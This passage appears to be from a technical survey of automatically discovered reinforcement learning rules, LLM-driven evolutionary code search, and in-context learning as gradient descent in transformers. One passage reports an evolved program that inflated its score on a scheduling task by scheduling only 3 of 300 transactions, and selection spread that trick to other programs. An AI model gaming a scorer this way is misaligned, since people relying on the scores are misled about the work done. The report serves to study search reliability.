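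According to a Google Research post, *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), the two new losses "consistently emerge" when the search starts from DQN. But in the paper's own repeat test, only two of ten searches with the same settings found DQNReg. Two others found equally good but more complicated losses, and the remaining six did worse.

### Letting the rule decide what to predict

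Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, removed the value function from the agent. Their agent outputs a policy and a list of 30 numbers, y, which has no preset meaning. An LSTM called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) decides how both should change. It reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards, from the latest step to the earliest. At each step, it receives the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It then outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ, and the agent's weights change by an amount proportional to:

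π̂ × gradient of log π(a | s) − α × gradient of the distance from y(s) to ŷ

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the chosen action. A positive π̂ makes that action more likely, and the second part, weighted by α, moves y towards its target. LPG does not take the state itself or the list of possible actions as input, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

At first, y is useless because nothing connects it to rewards. Meta-training has to give it a meaning and find a way for LPG to use it. The researchers did this with meta-gradients, which they calculated by backpropagating through the agent's own updates. In the one-weight model, for example, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight from 1 to 2.6, where the loss is 0.64. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is −3.2, and the slope of the weight with respect to the learning rate is 16. Their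 product, −51.2, is the slope of the loss with respect to the learning rate, which evolution strategies estimated earlier from a pair of runs.

The outer score in reinforcement learning is the return, and the environment usually cannot be differentiated. The outer loop therefore calculates how the updated agent should change its action probabilities to earn more reward, then traces that change back through the agent's updates to LPG's weights. To limit memory use, it traces back through only five updates at a time. LPG was trained on 960 agents in parallel, each in its own environment.

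LPG still depended on human-designed algorithms. Its outer loop used A2C, which has a value function, to calculate the meta-gradients. Meta-training was also unstable without several additions, including penalties for large updates and a program that chose learning rates for each environment.

The training tasks were 15 small environments. Some were grid worlds where the agent collects objects, and others were chains of choices in which the first action decides a reward at the end. LPG did better than A2C on most of them. The rule did much worse when it used an ordinary value function in place of y, so learning what to predict was important.

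The predictions contained something close to a value function. A small network could infer the true values from y almost as accurately as from temporal-difference estimates with the same discount factor, and more accurately for lower discount factors, which put less weight on the distant future. This comparison favours LPG, because y has 30 numbers and the temporal-difference estimate has only one. Predictions that started from different random values also converged to nearly the same result, although the design did not guarantee this.

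Agents trained with LPG then beat human scores on 14 of 57 Atari games, though LPG did worse than A2C overall. The transfer is striking, but it did not rely on the toy tasks alone. The researchers used two of the Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose among versions of the rule and its settings, and they added a small hand-written correction to the update for the Atari tests.

Agents beat human scores on more Atari games when LPG's meta-training included more environments. The kind of environment also mattered, as the chain tasks helped a great deal. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) built on this by adapting the grid worlds during meta-training, based on how the learned rule performed relative to a reference algorithm.

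### From a learned function back to a formula

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) left much less for the outer loop to find, then interpreted the result. They started from PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one round of updates. For each action, PPO uses a ratio r (here, not the reward), which is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and an advantage A, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average in that state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but stops doing so once r is too far from 1.

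The researchers replaced this limit with a small neural network that takes r and A and outputs a penalty. By design, the penalty is never negative and has no effect at r = 1. In theory, any penalty with these properties guarantees that the policy never gets worse, although real training only approximates the theory. The researchers took the value function, policy network and training settings from an existing version of PPO.

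Evolution strategies trained the penalty network on a single task, making a simulated four-legged robot called Ant run. The network started close to PPO's penalty. The resulting rule, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), also did better than PPO on most of the other simulated robots. One environment was probably enough because most of the algorithm was already general. LPG needed more varied environments because it had to learn what to predict.

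A version that started from scratch and trained on several robots did much worse than LPO, even though it used 350 TPU chips for two days. LPO needed four graphics processors for the same time. The from-scratch version learned to limit changes in a way that resembles PPO, but only for actions with a negative advantage. Both versions were still improving when meta-training stopped.

Lu and colleagues then plotted how LPO responds to different values of r and A, and wrote a formula with the same main features. Their formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), maximizes r × A minus this penalty:

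- If A is zero or positive: max(0, x − 2 tanh(x / 2)), where x = (r − 1) × A
- If A is negative: max(0, x − 0.6 tanh(x / 0.6)), where x = A × log r

The function tanh(x) is close to x for small values and levels off at 1, so the penalty is tiny for small changes and grows for large ones. When A is −1, for example, DPO lowers the action's probability until r is about 0.56. Below that, DPO raises it again, whereas PPO would stop changing it. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that look bad now but may turn out to be useful.

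DPO also pushes the policy less strongly towards actions that look extremely good. At r = 1.5, the push towards an action with an advantage of 8 is only about a third as strong as towards one with an advantage of 2. Such a high advantage may be an error in the value function. Both features keep the policy more varied, which many human-designed algorithms achieve by adding a reward for randomness.

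DPO performed as well as LPO. It omits some sharp spikes in LPO's response near r = 1, because including them did not help. As with Lion, researchers could simplify the discovered rule without making it worse. This was possible because LPO's penalty depends on only two quantities, while VeLO and LPG are much harder to reduce to a formula. Lu and colleagues warn that LPO may have adapted to details of the PPO code they used.

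### DiscoRL: the same idea on a much larger scale

In the DiscoRL project, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) returned to predictions without preset meanings. A neural network called the meta-network takes the agent's predictions and rewards as input and sets the targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its update rule is random at first. A large population of agents then learns with this rule, each in its own environment, and meta-gradients from all of them improve the meta-network.

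The researchers first trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games. They tested it without further meta-training on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. They then added both sets to the training environments to produce a second rule, Disco103. The final tests used the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which either rule had trained on. According to Oh and colleagues, DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents with far more weights than the agents used in meta-training.

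The rules improved as the researchers added more environments, more varied and complex environments, and more total experience. Disco103's extra environments were different in kind from Atari games, so comparing it with Disco57 cannot separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of their variety.

Some of the predictions DiscoRL discovered were about upcoming large rewards, and others were about how random the policy would soon be. An ordinary value function estimates total future reward, so it would not single out either of these. The released Disco103 still trains a separate value estimate, according to Luo (2026) in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*. People also designed the agents' networks, the optimizer that changes their weights and the form of the meta-network.

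The search for Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. It used about 320 times as many core-hours as the search for LPG, on a newer type of chip. Few other groups could repeat it, but DeepMind released the finished rule, and researchers tested it in 2026.

### What the released rule can and cannot do

Disco103 has a recurrent memory that lasts throughout an agent's training. The rule's weights are fixed, but its updates can depend on what has happened so far. Luo tested the memory's effect by multiplying all the rewards by a constant in Catch, a simple game where the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball. With its memory intact, Disco103 trained good agents at every scale tested from a thousandth to a thousand times the normal rewards. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the rule failed with rewards below the normal size.

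The memory can also hold the wrong information. Luo gave new agents with tiny rewards a memory from agents that had trained with huge rewards. The new agents' scores averaged 0.53 out of 1 when the memory could keep changing, but only 0.02 when Luo restored the old memory after every update. A memory from agents with the same tiny rewards gave scores of about 0.9 either way. The rule evidently uses the memory to adjust to the size of the rewards.

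In another test, Luo reversed the controls partway through training. Disco103 appeared to recover far better than DQN, but the two agents stored different amounts of past experience. When both stored the same amount, DQN did slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo also deleted the old experience at the moment of the change. Disco103's lead in the first comparison depended on how much old experience DQN had stored, so it is not evidence that the learned rule adapts better.

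In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 in cooperative tasks, where an agent's partner is learning too. In a short navigation test, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained Disco103 agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, so the team's improvement did not come from that agent's own skill.

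The results were better in Overcooked, a game about preparing soup together in a small kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The MAPPO agents had learned habits that depended on a particular partner, and they often collided with new partners.

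### Meta-training on randomly generated games

DiscoRL's results suggest that more environments would produce a better rule, but people have to design each one. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) builds games from random neural networks instead. In each game, one network turns the current state and the agent's action into the next state. Half of the reward depends on whether the action matches the choice of a second random network, and the other half is a third network's score for the new state. Gaspard kept 16 games in which a relative of DQN learned to do better than fixed patterns of actions.

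Starting from random weights, Gaspard then followed DiscoRL's meta-training procedure, but with smaller agents and a much smaller budget of about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule trained better agents than the untrained rule did on all 26 games tested, including four random games not used in meta-training and six games designed by people. The table shows average scores on those six after 4 million steps, with five agents per rule. Higher scores are better, even when they are negative.

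| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

What a rule learns from random games can therefore be useful in real ones. But DQN outperformed GREMLIN on all six tasks and Disco103 on four. The conditions were unusual for Disco103, because the agents had small networks that took the Atari games' memory as input instead of the screen. In DiscoRL's own Atari tests, agents learned from images for up to 200 million steps.

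GREMLIN came much closer to DQN on the four unused random games, covering an average of 96% of the distance between random play and DQN. The random games have a similar structure, and half of their reward gives immediate feedback on each action. In Acrobot, an agent must build up a swing before it can reach the goal. The 16 training games may have provided too little practice with delayed effects, although Gaspard notes that longer meta-training might also help.

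The learned rule's results also varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average. The other two scored 19 and 34, far below agents that used the untrained rule. Gaspard did only one meta-training run, so it is unclear whether another would produce a more consistent rule.

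## Search guided by language models that already know the literature

Lion's search changed programs at random, and DiscoRL's outer loop followed a gradient. In a newer design, a language model receives a program and its score and writes a new version, which an automatic test runs and scores. The best programs go back to the model for further changes.

### One cycle of the search

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, used this design to look for a better penalty for PPO, the part of the algorithm that LPO and DPO had replaced. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini the code for PPO's penalty, its score of 0.9697 and the conditions for a valid penalty, such as being zero at r = 1. The prompt also told the model that it knew such functions well from the literature and should refer to earlier work when possible. The search then went as follows:

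1. The model proposed a penalty that uses log r, and compared it to the penalties in several PPO variants.
2. The code crashed because it applied a yes-or-no test to a whole list of numbers at once. The search program sent back the error message.
3. The model corrected the test, and the penalty scored 0.9752.
4. The model tried a penalty that ignored whether the advantage was positive or negative. It scored 0.9406.

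The penalty from step 3 has two parts and is zero everywhere else:

- If A is positive and log r is above 0.2: A × (log r − 0.2)²
- If A is negative and log r is below −0.2: |A| × (log r + 0.2)²

PPO stops making a good action more likely once r, the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, reaches 1.2. With the new penalty, the gradient shrinks as r grows but never drops below about 40% of its full strength. For a bad action, the gradient changes sign when r falls below about 0.6, much as it does in Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). Lu and colleagues published DPO in 2022, so o3-mini may have learned the idea from its training text.

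This penalty was the model's first working proposal. The search finally selected it for the Ant robot, so none of the later proposals improved on it.

### Informed mutations

Each Lion search had to score at least 20,000 programs. According to Goldie and colleagues, a search with a language model usually scores only tens of them. This makes the language model search practical in reinforcement learning, where every score requires a full training run in a simulator.

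In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning and packing items into bins. The best models made frequent small improvements to already good solutions. Proposing more unusual solutions did not improve results. A model's ability to solve a task without search explained only part of the difference between models. The language model therefore largely determines where the search goes, unlike random mutation, which does not favor promising changes.

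### Evolved networks, formulas and language models compared

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding a learning rule. They used evolution strategies or meta-gradients to train neural-network rules, then searched automatically for a short formula that imitates each network, a step that was done by hand when LPO was turned into DPO. They also gave o3-mini a human-designed rule and asked it to propose new ones. They left out the Lion search's approach of evolving formulas directly because it would have needed too many training runs.

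Most of the rules came from a search on either Ant or four simplified Atari games, and the researchers then also tested them on other tasks. One of their targets was OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning whose 20 inputs include how far training has progressed and how active each node is.

| Part to replace | Neural network | Formula imitating the network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
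| PPO's penalty | Good | About as good | Worst on the search tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimizer, 8 inputs | Failed on Ant | Poor | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory | Good | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Good on the search tasks | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
| LPG | Worked | Not tried | Not tried |

The language model's rules generalized well partly because they stayed close to PPO or Adam, which already work on many tasks. The optimizers it wrote also used a learning rate that the researchers had tuned for each environment. When given OPEN's 20 inputs, the model could not combine the unfamiliar ones into a good rule. The researchers did not use it to replace LPG because they had no suitable human-designed rule to start from.

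The language model was fast and needed the fewest training runs. Training a neural-network rule needed the most. Finding a formula required a trained network but no further runs, and the time it took grew exponentially with the formula's length. Goldie and colleagues give these requirements as ratings such as "low" and "high", and they did only one search for each rule, so the comparison does not show how reliable each method is.

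### Recall or rediscovery?

Some of the proposed optimizers resemble published ones. One multiplies the step by 1.05 when the gradient has the same sign as its recent average and by 0.95 otherwise, which is the idea behind PowerSign and AddSign. Another includes a correction that the model labelled as coming from RAdam, a variant of Adam. A language model's rediscovery of a known idea is very weak evidence that selection tends to find it, because the model's training data probably described the idea.

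One response is to forbid the known ideas. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, searched over complete training rules, keeping only the policy network, its optimizer and the training loop fixed. Their first prompt banned temporal-difference learning, Q-learning, value functions that guide a policy, and policy gradients, which directly raise the probability of actions that earned more reward. It also banned cross-entropy methods, which repeatedly sample options and move towards the best ones, and imitation learning.

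Two searches used GPT-5.2 and two used Claude 4.5 Opus. Each search lasted ten generations, and each candidate rule was used to train 25 agents, five in each of five environments. A generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, so a whole search took about 1,200 processor-hours. The best rules from GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69 out of 1, while those from Claude scored between 0.37 and 0.47 under the same selection method.

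The researchers tuned the best rule from each GPT-5.2 search, called CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP, separately for each environment. The table compares them with PPO and the best of three other human-designed algorithms, A2C, DQN and SAC. Higher scores are better.

| Environment | Used in the search | PPO | Best of the other three | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | −134 | −106 | −109 |
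| Acrobot | Yes | −64 | −62 | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

The rules can train agents, including in new environments. However, these scores come from the best point in each training run, and the agents often got worse afterwards.

The ban did not keep known methods out. CG-FPD learns a model that predicts the effects of actions, tries out short action sequences in it, and trains the policy to copy the first action of the best sequences. It chooses those sequences with a cross-entropy method, which the first prompt had forbidden. The later prompts, which asked for mutations, did not repeat that part of the ban. DF-CWP-CP also plans ahead in a learned model. Planning is an obvious alternative for a language model trained on the field's literature and barred from using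 value functions or policy gradients, so the agreement between the two searches is not independent evidence. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms.

Removing a model's knowledge of an algorithm is a stronger test of reinvention than telling the model not to use it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes an attempt to make three language models forget well-known algorithms and then reinvent them. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without hints. More detailed hints raised the success rate. The forgetting may have been incomplete, so some successes could be recall. It may also have damaged related skills, which would make reinvention look harder than it is. The experiment can't be done with AutoML-Zero, because its random mutations contain no knowledge to remove.

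### AlphaEvolve and learning in games

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, to algorithms for games such as poker, in which players cannot see everything. One of these algorithms is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which improves its strategy over many rounds. At each decision, it keeps a running total of the regret for each action, meaning how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, so totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and zero. The final strategy is an average over the rounds.

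The search started from CFR+, a human-designed improvement on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Gemini 2.5 Pro could rewrite how the algorithm adds up regrets, turns them into probabilities and averages its strategies. The search scored each program by its exploitability, the amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply, after 1,000 rounds of four small games. The winning program, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability of the algorithms compared on 15 of 18 games. The search had not used 14 of those 18 games.

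Li and colleagues then removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered. The most important was a rule that leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average. That is half of the 1,000 rounds used for scoring, so the number may fit the length of the test better than it fits the games. The parts that quickly discount negative regrets and predict the next change in regret also mattered. Both build on earlier human-designed versions of CFR.

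A simplified program with only these three parts typically had about six times the exploitability of VAD-CFR on the four games used in the search, but about 24% less on the others. The code it left out had mostly adapted to the four search games, which shows that informed mutations do not prevent meta-overfitting.

The same project also searched for ways to choose opponents from a growing population of strategies. Some parts of the winning program made almost no difference even on the four games used in the search, and removing them slightly improved results on new games. Li and colleagues conclude that such searches are most useful for generating proposals that people then test and simplify. Each of their programs came from a single search, and many of the new games were larger versions of the original four.

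### An optimizer for language models

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to optimizers for training transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One agent suggests hypotheses, another writes candidate rules, a third tests them and a fourth reviews the results. The rules are written in a special language with building blocks such as momentum, signs and Muon's main operation. The search can also add new ways of combining blocks when it gets stuck.

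The selected optimizer, RS-MR, applies an operation like Muon's, rescales each row of the result and then reduces the update by different amounts in different blocks of the matrix. It updates only weight matrices, and AdamW updates the other parameters. The researchers tested candidates on progressively larger models and used longer training runs to choose the winner, because short tests can favour fragile rules. In their own benchmark, RS-MR outperformed Muon while using about as much memory.

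This is a practical result, but the building blocks already included the main parts of Adam, Lion and Muon. As with Lion, independent tests may shrink the advantage. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends testing discovered optimizers especially carefully across model sizes and training conditions.

### How much does selection add?

The best score in a search can rise even if selection does nothing, because the best of 200 independent attempts is usually better than the best of 20. To measure the effect of selection, researchers can ask the same language model for many independent programs and compare the best one with the search's best program.

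Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. The other simple method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs without favouring the best, did so on six. On one problem, the researchers' choice of what to search over made more difference than the search method. All three methods reached 0.3521, where lower is better, and all three reached 0.3482 after the researchers reformulated the problem.

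ShinkaEvolve's results also depended on the prompt. It matched its earlier published result in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints about packing circles into a square, but in only one of three runs without them.

Comparisons between evolutionary methods can be misleading too, because many published ones rely on a single run. Oved, Pony and colleagues ran three methods 40 times each on five tasks (*Evolution or Illusion?*, 2026). On a task of planning data transfers, one method, EvoX, ranked last by its average single run but first by its best of 40.

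The usual way of counting attempts also favours evolution. Each proposal in an evolutionary search uses more tokens than an independent sample because its prompt includes earlier programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that one proposal uses about as many tokens as six independent samples, so a search with 200 proposals should be compared with more than 1,100 samples.

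At equal cost, evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It was between 23% and 28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem, where repeatedly editing a good program continued to help. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, so a longer test would probably favour evolution more.

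Some apparent successes came from scoring errors. On a scheduling task, one program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. Selection then spread this trick to other programs, and in the worst run the 69 best distinct programs all used it.

None of these 15 comparisons involved a search for a learning rule, where editing a good program might help more. Given their results, though, a rising score in such a search is not enough to show that selection caused the improvement.

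### What this means for blind selection

Random mutation has to build a complicated learning rule through many small changes that survive selection. A language model can write one in a single step, as it did with the PPO penalty. Even when the search starts without a program, as in the work by Sygkounas and colleagues, the model has already learned how such algorithms work from the literature and is prompted to write one. These searches therefore cannot show how often blind selection would produce a learner from parts that do not learn.

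These searches are more informative about what selection does to programs. Selection favoured code that suited four particular games and spread a scheduling trick that did none of the intended work. Both problems came from the outer score, so they could also occur in a search that changes programs at random.

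## Learning that arises inside networks trained on tasks

Most of the searches described so far included a specific component for the update rule. A network trained only to do tasks has no such component, but it can learn by changing what it holds in memory while its weights stay frozen.

### Agents that learn in their memory

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network to learn in this way. At each step, the network receives the state of the environment, its own last action, the reward for that action and a signal showing whether the episode has ended. It plays several episodes of the same task and keeps its memory from one to the next. The researchers clear the memory before giving the network a different task. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights to increase the total reward over a task's episodes.

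Exploring can raise this score, even though the score has no explicit term for exploration. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent that quickly finds out what kind of task it faces can earn more in the remaining episodes.

Duan and colleagues tested the idea on bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. Each problem has several arms, and each arm pays 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent has to try enough arms to find a good one without wasting too many pulls on bad ones. The table shows the total reward per problem, averaged over 1,000 problems.

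| Method | 5 arms, 100 pulls | 50 arms, 500 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.9 | 249.6 |
| Always the best arm so far | 74.8 | 402.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 74.7 | 427.2 |
| Gittins index | 78.3 | 463.7 |
| RL² | 78.7 | 438.9 |

Thompson sampling and the Gittins index are human-designed methods with strong theoretical guarantees. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would average about 83 on the smaller problem and 490 on the larger one. The network learned about as well as the best human-designed methods on the smaller problem, but did clearly worse than the Gittins index on the larger one.

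When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, it did as well as the index. The network was therefore capable of better performance, but the outer loop had not found the weights for it.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained similar agents and studied how they learned. One of their bandits had 11 arms and allowed five pulls per episode. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, and a target arm, which changed from episode to episode, gave 5. The eleventh arm gave a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 meant that the target was arm 2. An agent that searches the first ten arms one by one gets a total reward of 11 on average, while one that pulls the eleventh arm first gets 20.55. With its weights frozen, the trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then the target four times.

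The learned procedure can also differ from the algorithm that trained the network. In another bandit task, the reward probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The agent's choices fitted a rule whose learning rate was higher when the probabilities changed quickly, although nobody had programmed the agent to adjust a learning rate.

What an agent learned depended on its training tasks. Agents trained on two-armed bandits where one arm was good whenever the other was bad did worse when the arms were unrelated. Training did not always succeed. In a task where the agent had to work out which of two unfamiliar pictures earned a reward, 43% of training runs with the better network design reached the best possible performance, versus 26% with a simpler design.

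Both teams designed the training to make their networks likely to become learners. They supplied the reward as an input, preserved the networks' memory throughout each task, and chose tasks that no fixed behaviour could solve. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their bandit agents, performance fell to chance. The outer loop still had to find the whole update rule, but the training setup provided everything such a rule needs.

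### How attention can carry out a gradient step

Large language models can also learn from examples in their input. Given a few labelled film reviews, a model can often label the next one, although its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning, and most language models acquire it without being trained specifically for it. One explanation is that the model performs gradient descent in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the input.

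The transformers behind these models represent each token as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of the other tokens and adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. Standard attention first turns the match scores into proportions with a function named softmax. Linear attention leaves out this step and uses the scores directly:

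output = sum of value × (key × query)

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this formula can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose that each token holds one example, an input x with its answer y, and the last token holds a new input x′ without an answer. A linear model predicts w × x and starts at w = 0. Its loss is half the average squared error over N examples. After one gradient step, its weight is:

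w = (learning rate / N) × sum of y × x

Its prediction for the new input is therefore:

w × x′ = (learning rate / N) × sum of y × (x × x′)

This is linear attention with x as the key, x′ as the query and y as the value. The layer's weights can store the constant at the front.

Suppose there are two examples, (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the new input is 4. The right weight is 3, so the right answer is 12. The learning rate is 0.2, which makes the constant 0.1.

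| Example | Key x | Value y | Key × query | Value × (key × query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 8 | 48 |

The last column adds up to 60, and multiplying by 0.1 gives a prediction of 6. Gradient descent gives the same result, because its first step moves w from 0 to 1.5, and 1.5 × 4 = 6.

The layer subtracts from each answer the part that the model can now predict, without storing the new w. The answers 3 and 6 become 1.5 and 3. A second layer repeats the calculation with these remainders, which raises the prediction by 3 to 9. A second gradient step would also give 9, since it moves w to 2.25. A stack of attention layers can therefore carry out one gradient step per layer. The same is true when inputs and answers are lists of numbers.

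Attention already multiplies keys by queries and adds up values, which is most of the computation in a gradient step on a linear model. Training only has to set the weight matrices so that the keys, queries and values hold the quantities the step uses.

### Do trained transformers use it?

The derivation proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each problem had ten examples with ten input numbers, and its answers came from new random weights, so the layer could not memorize them. On 10,000 fresh problems, the trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate.

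Two different calculations can give similar predictions, so the researchers also compared the layer's trained weights with those in the derivation. After a simple rescaling, the two sets matched closely, and averaging them left the loss unchanged. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse by the same amount. This is strong evidence that the layer performs gradient descent, because an unrelated method would be unlikely to fail in the same way.

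Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Their behaviour almost perfectly matched a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs in the directions where the data vary most, which corrects for the uneven curvature that makes the plain version zigzag. For a five-layer network, however, this match required fitting ten extra settings, and averaging the weights no longer worked. Transformers with softmax also matched less closely.

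According to *Context Collapse* (2026), *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proved that a transformer with the best possible weights performs one gradient step, adjusted for the shape of the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes curvature into account and needs fewer steps. The two views overlap, because the variant that matched the deeper networks also corrects for curvature.

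All these networks trained on regression problems, so they had direct practice in learning from examples. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* removed this practice and trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item is a list of numbers produced from the one before:

next item = W × current item + noise

W is a random matrix that differs from sequence to sequence. A network can't reach the lowest possible loss by memorizing one W, so it has to estimate each sequence's W from the earlier items in that sequence.

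In networks with one linear attention layer, training again produced an almost exact gradient step. Networks with several such layers were harder to interpret but very regular. Replacing the 3,200 weights in each attention unit with a formula that had 16 adjustable numbers barely changed the loss.

They then examined standard transformers with softmax. The first layer learned to pair each item with the one before it, which creates training examples with the earlier item as the input and the later one as the answer. In the remaining layers, attention was nearly linear when each item was a long enough list of numbers. The prediction errors of networks with three and seven layers followed almost the same curves as those of three and seven steps of a curvature-corrected gradient method. The researchers had tuned that method to predict well, not to imitate the networks. However, matching error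 curves are weaker evidence that the networks use this method than matching weights would be.

The trained networks could also solve regression problems that they had not been trained on. They received inputs and answers in turn, and their error rose briefly, then fell as the number of examples grew. The error rose at first because their first layer still combined every item with the one before it, so it also paired each answer with the next, unrelated input. Language models sometimes show the same early rise, possibly for the same reason.

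The researchers describe their networks as a toy model of mesa-optimization. They chose sequences, much more regular than ordinary text, for which fitting a linear model is close to the best strategy. The result therefore shows that training a network to predict the next item can produce a learner that fits linear models when doing so helps prediction.

### The dispute about language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these experiments provide little evidence about language models. A transformer may be capable of gradient descent, or acquire it from regression problems, without acquiring it from training on text. They tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and gave three main arguments against the theory.

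The first concerns the weights. If LLaMA used the weights in the derivation, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero. Far fewer are even close to zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that many different weights perform the same calculation. For example, a network that represented the inputs in a rotated coordinate system would have few zeros.

Their second argument is that a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, while LLaMA's predictions changed when the researchers reordered eight examples in its prompt. Reordering changed the predictions more than it did when the researchers trained the model on the same examples with methods that can depend on order. This rules out the simplest version of the theory but not every version, because a language model reads from left to right. An early example can't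 use information from later ones, so the order can matter even if each layer performs something like a gradient step.

Shen and colleagues compared putting examples in a model's prompt with training the model's weights on the same examples. The two methods gave clearly different probabilities for the next word. Prompting also needed far fewer examples. In sorting news stories by topic, training on eight examples gave 42% accuracy and training on 512 gave 69%, about what prompting achieved with only a few.

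This is good evidence against some researchers' proposal that prompting a language model is equivalent to training the whole model on the prompt. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the activations contain a small linear model, because that model would be separate from LLaMA's weights. Shen and colleagues also tried training only part of one layer, but they acknowledge that they could not test every part of the network and conclude that the theory remains open.

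A language model may use the examples mainly to recognize a task it already knows. For example, eight labelled news stories are very little data for learning what sport or business is, but they are enough to show that the task is to name each story's topic.

Whether in-context learning works by gradient descent was still unsettled in 2026. *Context Collapse* describes gradient descent as one of several theories of in-context learning. Another is that transformers average over all the hypotheses that fit the examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain with a single theory. The case for gradient descent is strong for small transformers trained on artificial data, but much weaker for language models.

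### How many tasks does it take?

Small networks are also useful for studying when training produces a learner. AutoML-Zero's search stored the answers when it had one task but found a learning rule when it had a hundred. Networks show a similar change but usually need more tasks.

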